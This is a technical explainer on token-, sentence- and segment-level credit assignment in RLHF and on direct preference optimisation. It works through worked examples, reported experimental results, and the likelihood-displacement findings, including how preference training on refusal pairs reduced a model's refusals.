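Each token's share depends on the absolute size of its effect. Suppose the Sydney answer is one step with a score of −1, and the tokens' shares are 0, 0.1, 0, 0.8 and 0.1. The rewards are then −1, −1.05, −1, −1.4 and −1.05. They add up to −5.5 instead of −1, so P2T doesn't preserve the total and isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. P2T adds these rewards to GRPO's advantages, which still depend on whether the final answer is correct.

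A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ordinary GRPO averaged 48.0% across seven maths benchmarks. Giving every token its step's score raised the average to 50.6%, and P2T, which treats tokens within a step differently, raised it to 53.8%. The 3.2-point difference between the two methods is good evidence that the extra detail helped.

The method's results depend on its design choices, though. With the weakest of three process reward models, P2T reached only 50.0%. Using the end-of-turn marker as the null token gave 50.3%, slightly worse than treating all tokens alike. Wu and colleagues also tried a version that used the sign of each effect, so that a token could be good even in a bad step. It scored 52.6%, below the version that ignored signs.

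Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, reach a different conclusion about direction. Their method, DATC, keeps GRPO's advantage A for the whole answer and uses gradients to decide how strongly it applies to each of the n tokens:

advantage at token t = A · n · exp(A · dₜ / τ) / Σ exp(A · d / τ)

The sum runs over all the tokens in the answer, and τ controls how evenly the weight is spread. The number d estimates how the score would change if the policy made the sampled token more likely. Because making one token more likely makes others less likely, d takes the alternatives into account. At "Sydney", the main alternative is "Canberra", so d is negative. A is negative too, so A · d is positive and "Sydney" gets extra weight.

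If A is −1.73, τ is 1, and d is −0.65 for "Sydney" and 0 for every other token, "Sydney" gets an advantage of about −3.8 and the other tokens get about −1.2 each. The average over all tokens is still −1.73. DATC used 5.7% to 9.1% more computing time than GRPO.

Hu and colleagues compared several methods on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a reward model that scored complete answers:

| Method | Average reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
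|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10.87 | 37.4% | 28.5% |
| RED | 6.14 | 13.2% | 22.3% |
| P2T | 10.96 | 36.4% | 29.7% |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| DATC with shuffled weights | 10.73 | 32.6% | 27.0% |

The shuffled version uses the same weights as DATC but assigns them to random tokens within the answer. It did worse than plain GRPO, so DATC's gain depended on which tokens got the weight. Removing the directional part of the calculation and keeping only gradient sizes reduced the AlpacaEval win rate to 1.5%. DATC's advantage was much smaller when training started from a Qwen model already tuned to follow instructions. There it raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 72.8% to 73.7%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

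RED's poor result may be partly due to the switch to GRPO, which has no critic that could learn to cancel out misleading scores for unfinished text. P2T was also run without the step scores it was designed for.

These runs trained the policy with LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains small additions to it. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) warns in *ARCA* that LoRA can spoil some token credits computed from the policy's own probabilities, such as how surprising each token was. These credits may become almost uniform or concentrate on a few irrelevant tokens. An experiment with such credits could therefore fail because of LoRA rather than a weakness of token-level credit in general. RED's credits come from the reward model, so this problem wouldn't explain its result.

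### Scores for unfinished and faulty answers

RED and SCAR both need meaningful scores for incomplete text. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete answers can give unfinished ones any score. It could, for example, score every unfinished answer 0 and still predict human choices perfectly. RED would then give the whole score to the last token, as ordinary PPO does. Real reward models may generalise better than this worst case.

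One remedy is to also train the reward model on the beginnings of answers. Rashid and colleagues assume that the beginning of a preferred answer is better than the beginning of a rejected one of the same length. People haven't judged those beginnings, but with enough data the scores predict which beginning is more likely to lead to the preferred answer.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead proposes giving unfinished text the score of its best possible completion. "The capital is" would then score +1, because Canberra could still follow. If no correction can follow "Sydney", that token lowers the score to −1, so RED's formula gives it −2 and every other token 0. No token could earn a positive reward under this rule, because adding a token only rules out completions. Both papers propose their scores for steering a frozen language model as it generates text,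 not for training a policy.

Better scores for unfinished text wouldn't fix a wrong score for the complete answer. If the reward model mistakenly gave the Sydney answer +1, ABC, RED and SCAR would all divide that +1 among its tokens. If the reward model were biased towards length, they would reward unnecessary words. Chan and colleagues note that optimising the score more effectively could make over-optimisation worse, although they saw no sign of this in their experiments.

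Li and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained a LLaMA policy with RLOO on separate scores for helpfulness and harm. Adding RED raised the average helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of safe answers fell from 44% to 37%, so finer credit did not resolve the conflict between the two aims.

### What a token actually contributed

*From Reasoning to Agentic* defines the causal contribution of a token by comparing what happens with it and with an alternative. Both versions must start from the same state, continue under the same policy and face the same scoring method:

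contribution = average score with the chosen token − average score with the alternative

A token's contribution depends on the alternative it is compared with. If the alternative is always "Canberra", "Sydney" contributes −1 − 1 = −2. If the alternative is a fresh draw from the policy, which chooses "Canberra" three times in four, the average score is 0.5 and "Sydney" contributes −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. Each figure is correct for its own comparison, so a claim about causal credit has to specify which comparison it uses.

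The survey treats anything else that only correlates with a token's importance as a proxy, unless researchers have checked it against such a comparison. Attention weights and RED's score changes are proxies in this sense. SCAR and P2T come closer because they estimate how the reward model's score would change if part of the text were missing. But they leave the rest of the answer unchanged, whereas a policy that had written a different city might have continued differently, and one that had written "Sydney" might have then corrected itself.

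The same distinction applies inside the reward model. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, can break a score down into contributions from each layer. It describes this breakdown as purely observational, unlike patching, in which researchers change part of the model's calculation and measure the effect on the score.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* also suggests that SCAR could serve as a gold standard for checking methods that need less compute. This seems to overrate SCAR. Shapley values divide the reward model's scores fairly, but some of those scores are for text full of blanks, which the reward model was not trained on.

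The survey ranks as strongest the evidence from restoring the exact state before a token, running both alternatives many times and comparing the average scores. Existing records rank next, but only if the recorded situations are comparable and both alternatives occurred in them. Otherwise, it may be impossible to tell from the records even whether an action helped or hurt. In the survey's example, a hidden coin flip decides every action and every attempt succeeds, so the records contain no evidence of what the other action would have done.

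The main experiments on ABC, RED, SCAR, P2T and DATC evaluate the credits by the policies trained with them. DATC's shuffling test also shows that the positions of the weights matter for training. To test whether the weights measure causal contributions, researchers could sample continuations at some of the tokens and compare the results, as Wang and colleagues did for PPO's critic in *TPPO*.

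## Fine-grained feedback: rating spans, sentences and segments

Methods that divide a whole-answer score have to infer which words affected it. Asking people where the mistakes are is more direct. Researchers then have to choose a unit of text for people to rate, because a rater can judge a sentence or a phrase but can say little about a token such as "-ing".

### Asking people to mark mistakes

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues trained a small language model to answer ambiguous factual questions using passages supplied with each question. Workers read one answer per question and marked three kinds of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support; and missing information.

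Workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a clause was irrelevant or a sentence contained a false fact. The researchers therefore trained one reward model to score clauses for relevance and another to score sentences for accuracy. They trained a third to score whole answers for completeness. The first two models give each clause or sentence +1 if it has no error and −1 if it has one. The completeness model gives a continuous score and was trained on pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss.

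PPO receives each score at the last token of the unit it applies to:

reward at token t = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × completeness − KL penalty

A score counts only if its unit ends at that token. Take the answer "The capital is Canberra. It lies on the coast." Canberra is inland, so the second sentence is false. Suppose the relevance model accepts both sentences and the completeness score is 0.5. Without the KL penalty, the first full stop gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and the second gets 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.15 = −0.05. Since a token's advantage counts only the rewards from that token onwards, "coast" gets no credit for the correct first sentence.

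For comparison, the researchers had the same group of workers rank pairs of answers and trained an ordinary whole-answer reward model on those rankings. The accuracy model detected no error in 81.6% of sentences from the policy trained with fine-grained rewards, 78.1% from the policy trained with whole-answer rewards, and 74.9% from the model before reinforcement learning. Relevance stayed the same with fine-grained rewards but got worse with whole-answer rewards.

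People also compared the two policies on 200 questions. They found the fine-grained policy's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They preferred its overall quality in 30.5% of cases and that of the other policy's answer in 24.5%. This difference, 61 answers against 49, could easily be due to chance.

This experiment changed both the unit of reward and the question raters answered. The whole-answer reward model agreed with people on only 57.2% of pairs, while the completeness model reached 70.9% on its narrower question. The fine-grained policy may therefore have done better because its labels were clearer, regardless of where its rewards were placed.

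A second experiment better isolates the effect of reward placement. The researchers trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward model. One policy received a single score at the end, while the other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused. When the sentence rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, so both policies had essentially the same total to maximise. When each policy wrote four continuations of a prompt, the most toxic one scored 0.081 on average with sentence rewards and 0.130 with a single reward, compared with 0.192 before training. The continuations were at most 48 tokens long, so earlier rewards helped even over short distances. However, the same classifier supplied both the rewards and the test scores.

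Separate reward models also reveal conflicts between aims. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the average answer length from 110 to 75. Without the relevance model, the average length rose to 179 because the policy copied large parts of the passages. Without the accuracy model, the policy answered more directly but made up more information.

### What the extra detail costs

Workers took about six minutes per question to mark the errors in one answer, and about the same time to compare four answers. Writing a good answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

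In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) measured how much time it takes to add span feedback to a comparison. Their annotators took 419 seconds to compare two long answers, and 455 seconds when they also highlighted what they liked and disliked and ticked the reasons. They evidently spent most of that time reading the answers.

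Low agreement between annotators was a bigger problem than time. They agreed moderately about which answer was better, but hardly at all about which exact spans to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had to mark every flaw, so two people could mark different ones without disagreeing. Still, a reward model trained to treat all unmarked text as good would learn from many false labels.

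CH-Wang and colleagues avoid this by not turning spans into rewards. The language model rewrites each disliked span in turn, and each rewrite gives a training pair in which the new version is treated as the better answer. In blind human comparisons, the resulting model reached a chess-style Elo rating of 1634, while a model trained on ordinary comparisons reached 1465. A gap that size corresponds to winning about 73% of the time, but the 95% interval for the gap ran from 4 to 247 points.

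### Learning segment rewards from ordinary comparisons

Most preference datasets don't mark errors within answers. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) learn rewards for short segments from comparisons of whole answers, much as the 2017 reward model learned rewards for single steps from comparisons of video clips.

The researchers set segment boundaries using entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is low within a familiar phrase because the next token is easy to predict. A new segment begins where entropy exceeds a cutoff of 1.75. The probabilities come from the supervised fine-tuned model, so the researchers can segment the training data once, in advance.

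The reward model scores each segment in the context of the text before it. The score of an answer is the average over its T segments, and the difference between two averages goes into the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( average segment score of chosen answer − average segment score of rejected answer )

Suppose the coast answer is split into "The capital is Canberra.", "It lies" and "on the coast.", with scores of 1.2, 0.1 and −1.0. The average is 0.1. A rival answer that ends with "inland.", which scores 0.5, averages 0.6. The predicted chance that people prefer the rival is σ(0.6 − 0.1), or 62%. The scores of the shared segments cancel, so only the endings affect this comparison.

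Segment boundaries don't necessarily fall at the most important choices. If the policy is choosing only between "Canberra" and "Sydney", its entropy is at most 1 bit, which is below the cutoff, so the city would stay in the same segment as the words before it. Comparisons of whole answers still constrain only the averages. Yin and colleagues show examples in which key phrases score high and repeated sentences score low, but they didn't check the scores against errors marked by people.

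During PPO, the method adjusts each segment's score by the mean and spread typical of its position in an answer, then divides the result evenly among its tokens. The table shows how the policies did on AlpacaEval 2, as win rates adjusted for length. Every row has a reward model trained for that unit:

| Unit of reward | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3.1-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 27.05% | 19.39% | 21.20% |
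| Sentence | 25.56% | | |
| Segment | 31.05% | 26.19% | 25.11% |
| Token | 27.82% | 22.48% | 23.84% |

With all three models, segment rewards did best and token rewards beat whole-answer rewards. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, token rewards did worse than whole-answer rewards with Phi-3-mini but better with the other two. The experiment is a weak test of sentence rewards because the software also split "sentences" at commas and colons.

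Adjusting rewards for position mattered at least as much as the choice of unit. Without any adjustment, the segment method's result with Phi-3-mini fell from 31.05% to 19.64%, well below the result with whole-answer rewards. The outcome of a comparison between units can therefore depend on how well each version scales its rewards.

### Scoring sentences by the change they make

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, March 2025) uses a trained segmenter to find sentence boundaries. The reward model outputs a score at the end of each sentence, and the sentence's reward is the change from the previous score. If the scores are 0 after the prompt, 1.0 after "The capital is Canberra." and 0.2 after "It lies on the coast.", the two sentences get rewards of 1.0 and −0.8.

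Simply adding these rewards would give 0.2, the final output, so the model would be an ordinary whole-answer reward model. Qiu and colleagues therefore use a weighted sum. The model learns the weights by comparing its hidden state at the end of each sentence with its hidden state at the end of the answer. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would give 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.08. This total goes into the Bradley-Terry loss, so errors in the intermediate outputs now affect the loss. The segment method of Yin and colleagues instead scores each segment directly and weights all segments equally.

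On RewardBench, the sentence model picked the better answer 80.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for a whole-answer model and 76.4% for a token-level one. Most of its lead over the whole-answer model came from reasoning problems. The benefit to the policy was less clear. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, answers from the policy trained with sentence rewards were preferred over those from a policy trained with whole-answer rewards 58.5% of the time, but only 51.4% after adjustment for length.

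Qiu and colleagues also took sentence rewards from the changes in an ordinary reward model's outputs, as RED does for tokens. The policy trained with their own sentence model beat a policy trained on these rewards 76.5% of the time, or 59.5% after adjusting for length. When Yin and colleagues used a whole-answer reward model to score segments, the AlpacaEval result fell to 14.39%. Both results suggest that a reward model needs training on the unit it will score. Qiu and colleagues also trained without a critic, which may have made the rewards from the ordinary model less effective, as it may have done to RED's rewards under GRPO.

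### Groups of tokens as actions

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps an ordinary reward model and its single score, but has PPO treat several consecutive tokens as one "macro action". The policy still writes one token at a time, but the critic makes one prediction per group, the tokens in a group share an advantage, and PPO multiplies their probability ratios into a single ratio. If an update raises the probability of each token in a group of five by 5%, the group's ratio is 1.28, which is above the usual limit of 1.2.

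Grouping tokens into larger actions reduces the number of steps between the early tokens and the final score. If each action covers five tokens, a distance of 100 tokens is only 20 actions. With λ at 0.95, 36% of a reward's direct weight remains over that distance, instead of 0.6%. The method is ordinary PPO when each group is one token, and it approaches RLOO and GRPO when one group covers the whole answer.

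Chai and colleagues tried several ways to end a group: after a fixed number of tokens, after a random number, at the boundary of a grammatical phrase, or before a token that would make the group less predictable. A fixed number worked best, even though fixed groups often cut through phrases, which is some evidence against the view that good units must be meaningful. The shorter distance to the reward probably explains much of the gain.

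The method matched ordinary PPO's performance in roughly 50% to 60% of the training time. Chai and colleagues tested models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and report final gains of up to 30% on summaries and programming, 18% on dialogue and 8% on question answering. In addition to a reward model, GPT-4 and human judges compared the answers, but on only 50 examples for each of the three writing tasks.

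### The argument that finer can be worse

*S2T-RLHF* argues that finer credit is not always better. People judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and a single token often means little outside its sentence. The reward model's score is also a noisy estimate of a judgement about the whole answer. Splitting that score among tokens adds no information about what people wanted, but it can concentrate the reward model's errors on a few tokens and make the updates unstable.

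The proposed remedy first estimates each sentence's influence as a vector. To do this, the software deletes one word at a time from the sentence, up to three times, and measures how the score and the sentence's embedding change. A formula based on Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing a joint gain, then gives each sentence a share of the score. When the vectors are at right angles, the shares are proportional to their lengths, so lengths of 3 and 1 give shares of 75% and 25%.

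The second step divides each sentence's share among its tokens, using weights from a small network that trains alongside the policy. In practice, these weights adjust a single advantage A for the whole answer:

advantage at token t = A · [ (1 − m) + m · clip(wₜ / average weight) ]

Here wₜ combines the sentence's share with the token's share of that sentence, and m sets the strength of the adjustment. If m is 0.5 and the clip function keeps the ratio between 0.5 and 2, each token gets between 0.75 and 1.5 times A. This range prevents one extreme weight from dominating the update, but it also gives every token the same sign as the whole answer. If the coast answer has a positive advantage, its false sentence is still rewarded.

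The main experiments trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy on Anthropic's dialogues. In further tests with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy, GPT-4o-mini chose the new method over ordinary PPO in 58.1% of comparisons and ordinary PPO in 28.4%. The split was 50.9% to 31.8% against ABC and 45.6% to 35.3% against SCAR, both token-level methods. A Qwen policy gave similar results. But when a reward model scored the main policies on five datasets, the new method lost three of its ten comparisons with ABC and SCAR.

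The evidence on stability is weaker. Over the first 1,000 steps, PPO's objective changed by an average of 0.0010 between checkpoints with the two-step method, 0.0062 with token weights alone and 0.0113 with ordinary PPO. But these averages come from three runs, and the reported spreads, from 0.013 to 0.034, are larger than the averages. Ordinary PPO was the steadiest on another of the paper's measures, the variance of reward scores.

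The clearest failure came at a learning rate more than three times the usual one. The rewards of ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, while those of the two-step method did not. This was a single illustrative run, so it shows that token-level splits can become unstable at a learning rate this high, but not how often they do.

The paper's ablations also complicate its case for sentence-level credit. The full method won 53.3% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Giving every sentence an equal share lowered this to 51.4%, while dividing each sentence's share evenly among its tokens lowered it to 48.5%. Varying credit among the tokens within a sentence thus seems to have helped more than varying it among sentences, though both differences are small. These results support limiting token-level credit more than leaving it out.

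Each training step takes 81.5% longer than with ordinary PPO, compared with 131.2% longer for SCAR. *S2T-RLHF* acknowledges that the method can't correct a wrong score and that mathematical proofs and code may not divide naturally into sentences.

### Does noise rule out token-level credit?

Token-level feedback does better in some direct comparisons. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, by Zhou, Ji and colleagues, trains a reward model to rewrite a rejected answer as the preferred one and to copy a preferred answer unchanged. The model might rewrite "The capital is Sydney." as "The capital is Canberra." The first three tokens get +1 each because they match the rewrite. "Sydney" gets −1, and the full stop gets 0 because the model would also have written one there.

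The researchers trained one policy on these token rewards and another on their sum, given as a single reward. On safety questions judged by GPT-4, the first policy had an 88% win rate against the starting model and the second had 71%. With a larger model, the win rates were 81% and 64%. The token rewards also reduced helpfulness less. Since both policies used the same scores, this is good evidence that assigning rewards to individual tokens can help. On dialogue summaries, the gain was only 3 percentage points, well within the reported spread.

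Noise alone doesn't rule out token-level credit either, since RED tolerated random errors in its token rewards and P2T gained from treating tokens within a step differently. The stronger objection in *S2T-RLHF* is that consistent errors, such as a reward model always favouring a certain phrase, don't average out. Limiting token weights reduces the damage, but it also limits the penalty for "Sydney" when the reward model is right.

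Only part of this evidence comes from human judgements. Wu and colleagues, CH-Wang and colleagues and Chai and colleagues asked people to compare the trained models' answers, though on a small scale. The policy comparisons by Yin, Qiu and Zhou and their colleagues, and those in *S2T-RLHF*, use language models or reward models as judges. No human comparison therefore directly tests the ranking of segments above both tokens and whole answers. The judges in *S2T-RLHF* also disagreed about which simpler version came closer to the full method. GPT-4o-mini rated the version with token weights alone higher, while the reward model rated the one that split the score only among sentences higher.

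## Direct preference optimisation: training without a separate reward model

PPO, REINFORCE and similar methods use a reward model, trained on comparisons, to score answers, and then update the policy using those scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) updates the policy directly from the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that this works because the policy's own probabilities can serve as the reward model. Training needs only the policy and the reference model.

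### From the RLHF objective to a loss on comparisons

The derivation starts from the usual RLHF objective, which is the average score minus β times the KL penalty. For a single prompt x, this is

Σ π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. If the policy could give each answer any probability, the best policy would be

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

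It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the score. The normalising term, Z(x), is the sum of these products over all answers. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

We can check that this policy is the best one by solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical.

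Suppose that the answers about Australia's capital differ only in the city, and that the policy is certain of every other token. With β at 0.1 and some small invented scores, the best policy is:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Other cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Reference probability | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Multiplied by exp(score / β) | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Divided by Z = 1.33 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

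For real text, nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving for the score:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The score still depends on Z, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The term β · log Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. In the example, this term is 0.028, and the other term is 0.072 for Canberra and −0.128 for Sydney. Adding 0.028 to each gives the scores of 0.1 and −0.1, but the difference is 0.2 with or without it.

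The last step is to put this difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of the best policy:

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Each of the two terms is the implicit reward of a whole answer.

Leaving out Z doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can represent. Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of reward functions related in this way includes one that can be written as an implicit reward, the one for which Z equals 1. They also extend the loss to rankings of more than two answers.

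### The loss for one pair

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of "Canberra" by 1 relative to the reference model and lowered that of "Sydney" by 1. If both answers had a probability of 0.3 under the reference model, "Canberra" is now at 0.82 and "Sydney" at 0.11. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.1, a margin of 0.2. The predicted chance that people prefer "Canberra" is σ(0.2), or 55%, and the loss is 0.60.

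Before training, the margin was 0, the prediction 50% and the loss 0.69. The loss has therefore changed little, although the policy now names Canberra about seven times as often as Sydney. To predict the 88% preference from the first reward model example, DPO would need a margin of 2, which means the changes in the two log-probabilities would have to differ by 20. A small β therefore lets the policy move a long way from the reference model.

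The shared opening has no effect on the loss. "The", "capital" and "is" add the same amount to both answers' log-probabilities, so the subtraction removes them. In DPO this happens for every pair with a shared opening, whereas RLOO's updates to the opening cancelled only because the policy happened to write both answers in the same group. The full stops don't cancel in DPO, because they follow different words. If two answers differ from the first word, nothing cancels.

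### What the gradient does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) ) · [ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. Training moves against the gradient, so each update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down. The factor σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) ) is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 at the start and 0.45 at a margin of 0.2. If the policy's implicit reward for Sydney were higher by 2, the factor would be 0.88, and if Canberra's were higher by 2, it would be 0.12. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly therefore get the largest updates. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this factor, the policy's text degenerated.

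DPO assigns credit much as RLOO does with two answers per prompt. Both push one answer up and the other down by equal amounts, and give every token in an answer the same weight. But RLOO's weight comes from a reward model and applies to answers the policy has just written, while DPO's depends on how the policy currently ranks two answers from a fixed dataset. DPO's implicit reward can be split into a number for each token, but the loss compares only the totals.

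### What the derivation assumes

DPO makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption as ordinary reward models. Zeng and colleagues point out that it also assumes the search for the best policy covers all possible policies. A neural network is less flexible because it uses the same parameters to produce every answer, so changing the probability of one answer also changes the probability of others.

When a pair has several labels, disagreement between labellers limits the margin, as it does with a reward model's scores. But many datasets have only one label for each pair. Widening the margin then always reduces the loss for that pair a little more, so the loss puts no limit on the margin.

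In the standard recipe, the reference model writes both answers and people compare them, but researchers often reuse public datasets whose answers came from other models. If the model that wrote the answers isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers and using it as the reference. This brings the reference closer to the data, but it may also contribute to DPO's best-known failure.

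### The original experiments

The 2023 experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters, small by today's standards. In the first experiment, GPT-2 models learned to write positive continuations of film reviews. A sentiment classifier labelled the training pairs, so its scores could serve as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and other methods, DPO gave the highest reward at every level of KL divergence from the reference model. It even beat a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

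The second experiment used the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Higher temperatures made PPO's summaries much worse but affected DPO's less. On news articles, which neither policy had seen in training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

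People also compared DPO's and PPO's summaries of Reddit posts directly, and chose DPO's 58% of the time. DPO's lead was small enough that GPT-4's verdict depended on its instructions. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when asked which was better and more concise, but 47% when the question left out concision.

For dialogue, the team trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on Anthropic's dataset. Among the methods that didn't need much extra computation for each answer, only DPO improved on the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4. It did about as well as generating 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The researchers used this best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in for PPO because they found no working PPO model for comparison. The public one they tried did no better than the base Pythia.

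### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends on the gap between two implicit rewards and not on their level. All three trained policies in this table have a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.60:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Canberra rises a lot | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Canberra rises less | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
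| Canberra falls | 0.11 | 0.015 | 0.875 |

In the last row, the probability of the preferred answer has fallen, but that of the rejected answer has fallen further. This often happens in practice. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports it for a small Pythia model trained on Anthropic's dialogues. *ACPO* (2026) reports it for models that take images as well as text, where the implicit reward of preferred answers rose briefly and then declined. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) followed individual answers while training a Llama 3 model on Reddit summaries for four passes through the data. Of the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.63% became still less likely in each of the next three.

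The KL penalty in the original objective should limit such drift, but Pipano and colleagues prove that an objective that penalises drift only on the answers in the dataset leads to exactly the same DPO loss. The best policies for that narrower objective give every dataset answer at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some answer outside the dataset is at least as good. For real prompts, such an answer nearly always exists. In this example, "It's Canberra." is one, so under such a policy the probability of the original answer would fall from 0.30 to 0.11 or less. DPO may not arrive at such a policy, but its loss doesn't rule it out.

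The fall matters only if the probability goes somewhere worse. A policy that moves from one correct wording to another has lost nothing.

### The starting model as a cause

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that some decline is to be expected. If the answers come from the reference model, their average implicit reward is

−β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This is zero before training, when the two models are the same, and negative as soon as they differ. For the best policy in the first Canberra example, the average is −0.028, even though Canberra's own implicit reward is positive.

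This average alone doesn't show that preferred answers must become less likely, because it also includes rejected answers. But if the reference model was fine-tuned only on the preferred answers, they are roughly typical of what it writes. The average then applies to them, and it has to go down because the policy has already learned to imitate these answers and can only move away from them.

In an experiment with Pythia on the Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers both declined when the model was fine-tuned first. Without fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the rewards of preferred answers stayed above zero. This supports the argument, but it is one comparison on one dataset. The argument also applies to an average over many answers, so it doesn't predict which preferred answers will become less likely or which answers will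 become more likely in their place.

### Similar answers as a cause

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found the same decline in a simpler setting. They trained models on a single prompt asking whether they agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They call this likelihood displacement, and describe it as catastrophic when the probability goes to answers with the opposite meaning. Preferred tokens also lost probability in models that had not been fine-tuned first, so the starting model can't be the whole explanation.

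Their explanation concerns the layer that turns a hidden state into logits. Each token has a list of numbers called an unembedding. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the unembedding by the corresponding number in the hidden state and adds up the products. A DPO update moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. If the two unembeddings are similar, the subtraction cancels much of what they have in common.

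Take invented unembeddings with two numbers, one for how negative a word is and one for how absolute. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 0) − (2, 1) = (−1, −1). Moving the hidden state by that amount has these effects:

| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Change in logit | −1 | −3 | +1 |
| Probability before | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Probability after | 0.23 | 0.002 | 0.77 |

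"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both. If the rejected token were "Yes" instead, the difference would be (2, 0), and "Never" would gain the most. That would be fairly harmless, because "Never" also disagrees with the statement.

Longer answers involve many hidden states, so Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity for them, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With H for the sum of the hidden states over an answer's tokens:

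CHES = H(preferred) · H(rejected) − H(preferred) · H(preferred)

A higher score means the model's internal representations of the two answers are more similar. To test the score, the team ranked the pairs in a public dataset by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier researchers had suspected as a cause, didn't predict the fall.

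The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set, then trained it to prefer refusals. Afterwards it refused only 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and refusals fell by a similar amount on test prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers had been refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. As with "No" and "Never", training moved probability to the opposite kind of answer, in this case compliance.

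*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also attributes the problem to links between answers. In practice, answers with related meanings affect each other, which the paper calls semantic spillover. If answers were independent, an update would raise the probability of the preferred answer, lower that of the rejected one and barely affect the rest.

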